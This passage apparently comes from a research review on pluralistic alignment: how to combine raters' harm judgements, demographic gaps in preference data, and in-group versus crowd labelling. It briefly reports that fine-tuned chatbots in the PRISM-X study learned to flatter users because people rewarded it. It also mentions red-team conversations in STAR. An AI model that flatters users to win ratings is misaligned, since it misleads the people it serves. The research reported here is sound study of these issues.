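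Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a good average doesn't guarantee fair treatment of a minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that when two outputs are nearly tied, both RLHF and Nash learning can end up always choosing the slightly more popular one, so switching to Nash learning wouldn't change which joke deaf users get.

### Keeping the judgements apart

The fourth answer to whose judgements should count is to stop merging them. A developer can pool separate judgements later but can't recover each group's votes from a pooled label. A record of 635 votes to 365, for example, doesn't show that deaf people voted 95 to 5. With separate records, the developer can use one set of weights for a children's app and another for a comedy writer's tool, and outsiders can ask what the weights are. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026)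 argues that no way of merging different preferences is neutral between values. It adds that someone in the minority on several matters gets a model that suits them badly on all of them.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the idea using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured distortion, which is how far the worst-served group fell short of its own best fixed mix of coffees. The groups were everyone together and overlapping groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. Nash learning on the pooled comparisons gave a distortion of 1.28, while serving the four coffees equally often gave 1.12. Pooling raised the average but left the worst-served group worse off than equal serving, which used no preference data. A policy that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced distortion to 1.08.

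This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the groups, partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, and the method has to know which groups each user belongs to. Coffee is also an easy case, because one person's choice of coffee doesn't insult anybody else.

### Predicting each rater and choosing a jury

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) treats each rater's labels as a separate task for a model to learn, so the model can predict how each rater would label a new text. This preserves disagreement, but a developer who needs one label must still combine the predictions. A simple average would give deaf raters the same 10% of the weight as before.

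*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each cluster. It reports better results than majority voting or modelling each rater separately, and uses fewer resources than separate models. Software chooses the clusters, which is convenient but risky for a small group. A deaf rater who agrees with most people about swearing and politics might end up in a cluster of hearing people, who would outvote her on jokes about deafness.

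Keeping every judgement also preserves mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a 2–1 split among raters could mean that one misread the post. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the least consistent raters in one dataset also gave lower harm ratings. Counting only the most consistent raters changed the majority label on 17 prompts. Giving less weight to inconsistent raters may therefore make the labels stricter as well as more reliable.

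*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of weights explicit. The developer decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. Software fills the seats at random with matching raters from the dataset, predicts each juror's verdict and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median of the averages.

Suppose deaf jurors would give joke A an average harm score of 3.5 out of 4, hearing jurors would give it 0.8, and the developer blocks anything that scores 2 or more. With one deaf juror on a jury of twelve, the typical score is about 1.0 and the joke passes. It fails only if at least six jurors are deaf. The method always returns a single verdict, so it can supply a label for training or decide whether to block an output. The developer has to choose the number of deaf jurors, which has the advantage that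 others can see and criticise the choice. The jurors' scores are also only predictions, and they would be unreliable for deaf jurors if the dataset had very few deaf raters.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) removes some of that discretion with a model that predicts which group a text may target and how members of that group would rate it. The model was 22% better at predicting both individual ratings and the target group's combined rating than a baseline that didn't model individual raters. Questions about people's experiences online reduced the need to ask for sensitive demographic details.

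A developer can directly give more weight to the people harmed by using the target group's predicted rating as the label. Deaf people's predicted ratings then set the labels for jokes A and B, but deaf people have no special say over a soup recipe. This method still produces one average for the whole group, so it overrules deaf people who like joke A. For a joke that insults two groups, the developer would also need a rule such as following whichever group objects more.

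### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward can't represent diverse preferences. Its method learns a separate reward for each group of people and trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off, so a group's size no longer matters. Some of its experiments used GPT-2 and concerned the sentiment and conciseness of text, which have little to do with harm.

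Applying the rule to the two jokes reveals a problem. Among hearing raters, joke A leads by ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. Among deaf raters, joke B leads by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only these gaps, so somebody has to choose a zero point for each group before comparing their rewards:

| Zero point for each group | What the rule compares | Best chance of telling joke A |
|---|---|---|
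| The joke the group prefers | Losses | 22% |
| The joke the group likes less | Gains | 78% |

(The percentages ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model.) A technical decision about zero points can reverse the rule's result, even though the rule appears to remove the need for weights. If the model had to give everyone the same joke every time, joke B would win under the first zero point and there would be a tie under the second.

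Somebody also has to define the groups. If the developer sorts people only by age, the rule won't protect deaf people as a group. If the developer recognises a tiny group that hates all jokes, that group could control the result. Brodkey and colleagues also criticise a related method that minimises the worst group's training loss. Other groups can remain far from the best result available to them, because improving their results doesn't reduce the loss being minimised.

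Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a cautious alternative that works without anyone naming the groups. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each output, and the developer trains the chatbot to do well at the low end of the range. They tested this on Anthropic's combined data on helpfulness and harm, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and one version of the cautious model did so 13% of the time. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The hidden difference in the data was between two labelling tasks, not two groups of people, so the result doesn't show that the method would protect a minority. The developer also chooses how far down the range to look, and a very low setting could make the chatbot avoid anything a few raters dislike.

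### Giving more than one answer

All of these methods can end in a single verdict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect several views in what it produces:

- Overton pluralism, in which the model presents every reasonable answer (the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable)
- steerable pluralism, in which the model adopts a particular perspective when asked
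- distributional pluralism, in which the model's answers match the proportions found in a chosen population

Overton pluralism suits questions of opinion, such as whether jokes about disability are acceptable, because one reply can explain several views. An earlier system produced such replies by having a separate model summarise the outputs of models trained for different communities, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to produce them directly. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. The approach also works badly when the user wants a joke, because a reply that contains both jokes still contains joke A.

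Distributional pluralism has the same weakness as matching the raters' split, since the model would tell joke A 63.5% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) offers a more coherent version. Its method learns a set of reward functions whose disagreements match those among raters, without knowing who the raters are. With eleven reward functions, seven might favour joke A and four joke B. Each function produces a version of the model with a consistent outlook, but someone must decide which version answers a given user. The paper also proves that leaving out extreme outliers barely affects how well the set matches the raters overall. This is reassuring if the outliers are careless raters, but less so if they are a very small minority.

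Steerable pluralism includes adapting a model to an individual user, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). This could work well for a deaf user who tells the chatbot what she finds insulting. But the developer still decides which perspectives are available and how the chatbot responds when it has no information about a user. A deaf user who would rather not say she is deaf gets the default, which may be joke A.

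The chatbot's output may also harm someone other than its user. A hearing man who likes joke A could ask for that sort of humour and be satisfied with the result. If he repeats the joke at work, his deaf colleague has to put up with it, although the chatbot adapted to his preferences and not hers.

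## What models learn when different groups supply the ratings

The calculations about jokes A and B assume ideal fine-tuning, which real training only approaches. If women and men rate outputs differently, models trained on each group's ratings might also behave differently, or the other changes made by training might obscure the difference. Training both models and comparing them would test this directly.

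*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied this with ratings from 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five chatbot replies to gender-related prompts, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and scored each reply from 1 to 5 on toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-reply pairs, with about three raters per pair.

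The replies came from a small model without safety training. To get a wide range of replies, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. Raters disagreed to some extent on about 85% of the replies.

### The gaps between raters

Ali and colleagues estimated group differences with an ordinal regression, which is used for ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between steps. The regression estimates how the odds of a higher rating change with the rater's gender, country, age, politics and ethnicity, while accounting for strict raters and unusual replies.

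| Comparison | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Chance of a higher rating, if the second group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotyping | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black and White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |

The paper describes the first result as men rating replies "18% less toxic", but the 18% is a reduction in odds, which here means a drop of about five percentage points. (The abstract also gives 27.9% for conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness. That figure belongs to sensitivity, and the correct one is 27.1%.)

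Neither ethnicity nor politics had a significant effect on toxicity ratings. Those groups did differ in their ratings of emotional awareness, but that means how well a reply recognises the user's feelings, so it isn't really a judgement of harm.

### The gaps between models

The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune a separate model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven starting models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and averaged the results. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the new outputs on a scale from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

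Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', so about five more outputs in every hundred passed. Training on White raters' judgements instead of Black raters' gave a similar gap of 0.046.

So differences between groups can persist after training. The second and third results seem reversed at first, because conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the original replies, but the models trained on their ratings showed less of it.

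This is possible because DPO trains the model on which reply a rater scored higher. A rater's general leniency raises both scores, so it doesn't change what the model learns.

Very lenient ratings can teach a model less, though, because the scale stops at 5. Suppose a strict rater gives a warm reply 4, a polite one 3 and a curt one 1. A rater two points more lenient would give them 5, 5 and 3, and the model would no longer learn that warm is better than polite. If conservative and Black raters used the top of the scale more often, their ratings may have contained fewer useful distinctions.

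The groups may also define emotional awareness differently. Black raters might prefer replies that are frank about a problem, while GPT-4o-mini might pass only replies that name the user's feelings. A model could then learn exactly what Black raters wanted and score lower as a result. Ali and colleagues favour an explanation of this general kind, saying that the groups differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality, but their scores don't distinguish it from the effect of the scale.

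The obvious test is to have Black and White raters judge both models' outputs without knowing which model produced them. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) set out to do something similar with simpler models that classify text. It trained them on different groups' fairness judgements, aiming to test them on labels from the whole population and from separate groups.

### How much to trust the gaps

Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against two human experts on 50 outputs and found 85% agreement. With so few outputs, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Random scoring mistakes would mostly shrink the gap between two models, but a consistent bias toward one group's style could create a gap. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that different language models' ratings were closest to those of different demographic groups. Rescoring the outputs with several graders would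 therefore be an inexpensive and useful check.

The small p-values (0.010 or less for all three gaps) show that the gaps were fairly consistent across seven models, but all seven learned from the same people. Another set of women and men might have produced a different gap. The comparison by ethnicity rests on especially little data, because only 138 participants were Black. Each participant rated five replies, which gives at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness per group. The Black and White raters also probably judged largely different replies, since each participant's replies were drawn at random.

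A better control would divide the raters at random and train a model on each half. If random halves often produced gaps as large as 0.046, the result for ethnicity would be weak evidence that the raters' ethnicity affects the model.

The starting models were also weak. Two of the seven scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All seven had little or no safety training, so almost any sensible feedback could improve them. A current commercial model has less room to improve, and its other safety training might hide a difference of a few hundredths. There appears to be no replication with new raters or stronger models yet.

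### Does keeping disagreement make models safer?

Ali and colleagues' most striking claim is about how developers combine raters' judgements. They trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how much each one reduced toxicity compared with no fine-tuning. They don't report how many examples each version contained, but readers can estimate the number of labels from the number of ratings and replies.

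| Version of the ratings | Estimated labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest step | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's verdict per reply | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | about 260 | −0.039 |

The paper found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and by about six times as much as requiring full consensus. It concludes that disagreement among raters is informative and that suppressing minority views weakens alignment.

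The comparison with full consensus is poor evidence for this. The consensus model had about a twentieth as many labels as the model trained on every rating, so it would probably have done badly even if disagreement were pure noise. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that requiring consensus leaves fewer examples. A fair test would train every model on the same number of labels.

Dataset size can't explain everything, because averaging also leaves one label per reply and did much better than majority voting. But averaging also complicates the paper's conclusion, because it removes the record of who disagreed and still did about as well as keeping every rating.

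A simpler explanation is that majority voting works badly with three raters and a five-point scale. If the ratings are 1, 4 and 5, there is no majority, and because the researchers broke ties at random, the label could be any of the three. The average would be about 3. When a reply has only two raters, every disagreement is a tie. Majority voting was therefore often close to picking one rater at random, and these two methods had nearly the same effect (−0.158 and −0.146).

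On this explanation, averaging works because it cancels out individual quirks, which is almost the opposite of treating disagreement as valuable. The paper's view has some basis, because averaging lets a dissenter pull the label towards her own rating. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 average to 2 after rounding, while the majority label is 1. But the experiment doesn't show that the dissenters were right about harm, or that they would have preferred the resulting model.

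Keeping every rating is also still a form of pooling, because all the ratings train one model.

### The group against the other choices

The paper's other experiments show how much the choice of raters matters compared with more technical decisions. One converted the five-point toxicity ratings into a yes-or-no scale. Another compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several outputs for a prompt and reinforces those with above-average scores.

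| Choice | Difference in toxicity | Difference in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 | not significant |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | not significant | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters' ratings | not significant | 0.046 |
| Five-point or yes-or-no scale | 0.044 | – |
| Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 | – |
| Ratings of toxicity or of emotional awareness | 0.097 | not significant |
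| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

For toxicity, whether women or men supplied the ratings had the smallest of these effects. It mattered about a third as much as which question the raters answered, and a quarter as much as the training method. Training on all the toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, and switching from men's ratings to women's reduced it by about a seventh as much.

For emotional awareness, the political and ethnic gaps were nearly as large as the gap between training methods, and more than half the size of the 0.083 improvement from training on everyone's ratings of that quality. Ali and colleagues' claim that technical choices had even stronger effects than demographics is clearly true only for toxicity.

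Some of the technical gaps probably also reflect differences in the amount of data. The yes-or-no version dropped every "neutral" rating and merged "agree" with "strongly agree", so it provided fewer training examples. Because the researchers converted it from five-point answers, it also doesn't show how people would answer a yes-or-no question. Disappointing results from one GRPO setup don't establish that the method works poorly in general.

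### When every reply is alike

A group's ratings can change a model only if the replies it rates differ in a way the group cares about. If a chatbot offers deaf raters four jokes and all of them mock the deaf man, their choices can't teach it to tell joke B. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that this is a serious problem for preference data.

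The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies that language models had written to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of these replies to represent opposite values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or personal freedom against economic and physical security. In every country, people's choices were spread widely across these values.

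The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all of the English replies leaned towards secular reasoning and personal freedom, and by the researchers' measure they matched only 41% of people's preferences. Generating more replies from the same model didn't help much. On average, a set of four included a reply that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

To see how this affects training, Zhang and colleagues simulated groups of raters who always preferred one kind of value. GPT-4o made the raters' choices, so this simulation doesn't show what a model would learn from real French or Indian raters. But the simulated groups were far more consistent than real ones, which makes this a very favourable case for learning.

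Even so, training on replies from ordinary sampling mostly failed. The fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict, even when the replies came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four replies that represented diverse values. Models fine-tuned on those replies won roughly 70–90% of comparisons.

GPT-4o also judged those comparisons. Using the same judge for training and testing makes sense here because the aim was to test whether a model could learn a given preference, but it would be a weakness in a study of what people want.

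This may help to explain why Ali and colleagues found differences between groups. Some of the replies in their study came from a model posing as a believer in patriarchy and others from the same model promoting equality, which gave women and men much to disagree about. Ordinary preference data might produce smaller gaps. A developer who recruits a diverse pool of raters but shows them four nearly identical replies could wrongly conclude that the groups agree.

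Zhang and colleagues used the more varied replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 real people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can check how far raters disagree about them.

### Countries and individuals

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, tested whether models can learn the values of whole countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in an international survey of values. Language models turned each person's answers into realistic dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the answers and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, none of them made by a person.

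Agarwal and colleagues used PLURAL to train separate models for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. An AI grader scored the models on nine cultural traits, such as how strongly they favoured rewarding performance, and the researchers compared the scores with those of middle managers from each country in an older study. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by up to 27.7% and did better than training on Community Alignment, even though that dataset contains real people's choices. The researchers argue that choices between ordinary chatbot replies don't isolate cultural values well.

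People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the PLURAL models' replies to be more typical of their countries' values. The researchers showed them the prompts on which the models differed most. The differences would be harder to notice in everyday use. The researchers also asked what is typical in a country, which can differ from what a particular person there finds harmful or wants from a chatbot.

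An experiment with individuals suggests that most of the benefit of fine-tuning doesn't depend on whose ratings a developer uses. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to several versions of the same model without knowing which was which. One version had learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another had also adapted to that person's own ratings.

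On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original model and the personal version 5.8 points above it. Three quarters of the gain therefore came without any personal adaptation. Personal adaptation may have added so little partly because the typical participant had supplied only 19 comparisons to learn from. The ratings also covered everything people like in a conversation, and people may disagree more about harm.

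Everyone's ratings taught the models some undesirable traits. The fine-tuned versions wrote longer replies, flattered users more and acted more like a friend. People rewarded these traits, so a more diverse pool of raters wouldn't necessarily remove them.

The same experiment gives another reason for caution about Ali and colleagues' scores. The researchers had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the versions. Its rankings matched people's overall order fairly well, but when it judged the real conversations, it ranked the pooled version above the personal one. An AI grader can apparently detect that fine-tuning helped and still rank two fine-tuned models in the wrong order when the difference between them is small.

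### Raters chosen because the harm concerns them

None of these studies selected raters because they were the people an output would harm. Ali and colleagues come closest, since women rated replies about gender and many of the prompts insulted women. But some replies were about men, and they recruited women to balance the sample, without asking whether participants had experienced the kind of abuse they were rating.

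Smaller groups that gender-related outputs can harm had almost no influence. Only 18 participants used the pronouns "they/them", and their 90 toxicity ratings were too few to train a separate model. A study of jokes about deafness would have the same problem if it relied on a general sample.

In a direct test, researchers would recruit equal numbers of deaf and hearing raters, have both groups compare the same varied set of jokes, and train a model on each group's choices. They would also train models on random halves of the combined pool to show how large a gap arises by chance. New deaf and hearing judges would then compare jokes from the deaf-rated and hearing-rated models without knowing which model wrote them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that deaf people prefer one model 55% of the time, the researchers would need about 800 comparisons, each from a different deaf person. If each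 person judged several jokes, they would need fewer people but more comparisons in total, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

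## How the labels of affected groups compare with those of a crowd

The closest evidence comes from studies that gave the same material to in-group raters, who belong to the group a text is about, and out-group raters, who don't. Most of these raters labelled social media posts, not chatbot replies, and none of the studies compared deaf people with hearing people. But the studies do show how far an affected group's labels can differ from a crowd's, and in which direction.

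### How large the gaps are

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool scored each of the same 25,500 comments from news sites on a four-point toxicity scale. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither group.

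The African American pool's average score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did on 12.5%. Chance could account for much of this disagreement, because each average comes from only five scores. If individual scores for a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two panels of five from the same pool would differ by a point or more over 10% of the time.

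Goyal and colleagues also estimated how each specialised pool's odds of applying a label compared with the control pool's. The table restates their results so that 1 means no difference and a higher number means the specialised pool used the label more.

| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
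| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If a rater had a 20% chance of calling a comment an identity attack, odds 1.10 times as high would raise that chance to 21.6%. The odds ratios for threats are larger, but the pools' average threat scores differed by a point or more on at most 0.5% of comments. The calculation seems to treat all 382,500 ratings as independent, so the p-values are probably too low.

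More importantly, these ratios cover every comment, including the third that mentioned neither group. So they show whether LGBTQ raters were stricter in general, but don't isolate how they judged comments about LGBTQ people.

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans to label 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. A language model had written the original statements, and GPT-4o invented an online conversation around many of them. Three raters from the group concerned and three from outside it scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. The researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

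The two sides reached opposite verdicts on 27.5% of posts, but panels of three are unstable. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the eight groups, and 40% of posts were toxic. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that two panels of three from the same pool would reach opposite verdicts on 18% to 26% of posts. Most of the 27.5% could therefore be ordinary disagreement between individuals, which would fit the earlier finding that people differ more than groups do.

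### Which way the gaps point

Several studies found that in-group raters differed from the crowd in a consistent direction, though some found them stricter and others more lenient. Individual quirks alone would not explain this, because they would make in-group raters stricter about as often as more lenient.

The largest of them is Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. They analysed a collection in which 10,000 people had rated 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter on ten aspects of hate speech, such as disrespect and dehumanisation. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the student. Here it separates the hatefulness of a comment from the strictness of the rater:

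log(odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − tolerance of the rater − threshold for that step

A question about genocide has a higher difficulty than one about disrespect, because fewer comments go that far. Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 2, the question has a difficulty of 1 and the threshold is 0. The odds are then about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the higher rating if the rater's tolerance is 0.5, and about 1.6 to 1 against it if the tolerance is 1.5.

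After the model accounted for these differences, Sachdeva and colleagues found that raters were still more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. The model estimates hatefulness from the ratings, so this result shows that in-group raters found the comments more hateful than the pool as a whole did, not that the pool was wrong.

Research on chatbots suggests the same. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people tried to make a chatbot break particular rules, in 8,360 conversations. Some had to get it to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a named group, such as Black women. Two raters from that group then usually judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained their verdicts. If their verdicts were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, another member of the group read both explanations and gave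 a third verdict.

To test the value of matching, Weidinger and colleagues also collected labels from out-group raters. In-group raters alone labelled 59% of the conversations about demographic groups, out-group raters alone labelled 24%, and both labelled 17%. The researchers report that matching produced "more sensitive annotations". In-group raters could be better at perceiving harm or just have a lower threshold for reporting it, and it is hard to tell which because the two groups labelled so few of the same conversations.

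In ModelCitizens, out-group raters called posts toxic more often than in-group raters did, especially posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. Posts about Asian people were the main exception, because out-group raters more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were roughly equally common.

One possible explanation is that in-group raters are better at telling attacks from harmless remarks. Suppose they flag 80% of real attacks on their group and 10% of harmless mentions of it, while out-group raters flag 65% and 30%. Which side looks stricter then depends on the material:

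| Attacks as a share of the material | In-group raters flag | Out-group raters flag |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 62% |
| 20% | 24% | 37% |

The percentages are invented, but the studies did use very different material. STAR's conversations were deliberate attempts to produce violations. Suvarna and colleagues chose their original statements so that half had already been rated harmless, which made more false alarms possible.

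Some of Goyal and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. One comment sarcastically complained that people call a white man who shoots police officers mentally ill instead of a terrorist. All five control raters marked it toxic, and no African American rater did. Four of the five control raters also objected to a comment by someone who feared for their gay relatives, but no LGBTQ rater did. Another comment pointedly mentioned that a killer was black and his victims were white. All five African American raters marked it toxic, and no control rater did. The control raters seem to have reacted to the subject in the first two cases and missed the insinuation in the third. These comments are among the 100 on which the groups disagreed most, so they illustrate such disagreements but don't show how common they are.

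The wording of the question may also matter. Everyone in ModelCitizens judged how toxic a post would be to the group it was about, so out-group raters had to guess at harm to other people. Some of the extra harm they reported could reflect caution, like that of the White raters in DIVE, whose scores rose when they judged harm to others. A developer could check by asking both in-group and out-group raters how harmful a post is to them personally and how harmful it is to the group.

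### What in-group labels taught a classifier

Suvarna and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to classify posts as harmful or not. They trained separate versions on in-group labels, out-group labels and a majority vote of the two, and tested them on 669 other posts.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both | 74.9% |
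| In-group | 75.2% |

The paper argues that in-group labels provide a more reliable signal, which pooling dilutes. But their accuracy advantage was only 0.3 points over the majority vote, or about two posts, and 2.9 points over out-group labels, or about 19 posts. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The test also used in-group labels as the correct answers, which favours the model trained on them. Even so, out-group labels produced about three quarters of the improvement.

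In-group raters supplied half of the votes in this experiment, which made it unusually easy for the pooled labels to reflect their judgement. An ordinary crowd would include far fewer Jewish or Muslim raters, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the crowd's pooled labels would reflect those raters' judgement. It is better evidence that a developer who recruits equal numbers of in-group and out-group raters may lose very little by pooling their labels.

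Neither specialised pool's labels produced a clearly better classifier in Goyal and colleagues' tests. They trained a version of BERT on each pool's labels and measured how often it scored a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did so 79% of the time, compared with 75% for the control model and 71% for the African American model. On ordinary news comments, the order was reversed, with the African American model at 91%, the control model at 90% and the LGBTQ model at 87%. People outside the specialised pools supplied the correct answers for both tests, so the results can't show which model would best satisfy African American or LGBTQ readers.

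### When only one side knows the context

An in-group rater may know more than an outsider because of who she is, or because somebody told her more about the text. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) shows how easily a study can confuse the two explanations. In the study, 321 raters judged 1,198 Reddit posts from forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers, deciding whether each poster was in distress and, if so, whether the poster was seeking support. A chatbot needs to make similar judgements to decide how to answer an unhappy user, although they aren't judgements of harmful content.

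About four in-group and four out-group raters judged each post. The researchers combined the in-group verdicts into a community label, then checked how often individual raters matched it, leaving out an in-group rater's own verdict when checking that rater. In-group raters matched the label on distress 82.3% of the time and out-group raters 80.5%. After adjusting for differences between posts and between raters, the odds of a match were 1.18 times as high for in-group raters, with a plausible range of 1.01 to 1.39. Being in the group made no difference to how often raters matched the label on whether the post's author wanted support.

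The effect on distress varied by community. Mothers and fathers had about 1.6 times the odds of matching their community's label that outsiders did, while veterans did no better than outsiders. Neither parent group's result remained significant after the researchers corrected for six comparisons, so it isn't clear which communities account for the overall effect.

Aquilina and colleagues had mostly selected posts with strong signs of distress, and an outsider can probably recognise a father's despair if he describes it at length. They therefore repeated the analysis on 240 posts drawn before that selection. The odds ratio rose to 1.32, and larger differences appeared in what people saw:

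- Fathers had about seven times the odds of seeing distress in other fathers' posts that outsiders did, although the plausible range ran from 2 to 22.
- Veterans thought that 63% of the posts they judged from the veterans' forum sought support, compared with 86% for outsiders. This gap narrowly missed significance after correction.

Fathers may notice distress that others miss, while outsiders may mistake a veteran's description of a problem for a request for help. Giving in-group raters extra weight would therefore shift the labels in different directions for different communities.

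The design can't show that shared identity caused these differences, because in-group raters also had more context. They knew which forum a post came from, and those who didn't already use it had to browse it for 5 to 10 minutes. Out-group raters saw only the text. Anyone might read "I haven't slept in three months" differently after learning that a new father wrote it.

Context may matter more than long experience with the forum. Outsiders matched the community's label 80.5% of the time, in-group raters who were new to the forum 82.1%, and in-group raters who already used it 82.6%. The two in-group rates did not differ significantly, and newcomers already showed most of the small gain over outsiders. But their advantage could come from being fathers or veterans like the forum's members, from browsing the forum, or from both.

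### AI models and other people's distress

Aquilina and colleagues also compared AI models' labels with the in-group labels. For the AI figures in the table, the models received only the text and the instructions, with no information about the community. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Who judged the posts | Matched the in-group label | Saw more distress | Saw less distress |
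|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group people | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo 3 | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral 3 | 59% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 19% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 10% | 34% |

The first three models, which are small or medium-sized and open, all rated distress higher than the in-group raters did, and they erred in that direction more often than out-group people. Lack of community knowledge can't fully explain this, because the out-group people lacked it too and their errors were balanced between too high and too low. When the in-group raters saw no distress or only mild distress, the open models were right only 31–44% of the time.

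The larger commercial models varied more. Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to overrate distress. GPT-5 was balanced overall but still overrated it in the none-to-mild cases, while Claude Opus 4 more often underrated it. Newer models have replaced all of these, so their ranking matters less than the finding that models with similar accuracy made opposite errors. A developer who swaps one AI grader for another could change the direction of the errors without noticing any change in accuracy.

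Telling the open models which community a post came from, sometimes with examples, made them exaggerate distress less but miss it more often. On posts from the women's forum, the share of underestimates rose from 8% to 17%. This could do more harm than good if the aim is to avoid overlooking someone in serious trouble.

### Disagreement within an affected group

So far, each group's combined verdict has represented the whole group. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) shows how much disagreement a combined verdict can hide. The three researchers, who work at Microsoft, built a test of harm to disabled people with help from workshops involving more than 100 disabled participants. Disabled contributors could effectively veto any category of harm that they didn't consider meaningful. The test has 175 prompts in twelve categories, including physical danger, stereotyping, pity and erasure,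 which means ignoring a disability where it matters.

Four raters with experience of disability first judged the prompts. They agreed fairly well on how harmful each prompt was, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. Each rater tended to give the highest scores to categories close to their own disability.

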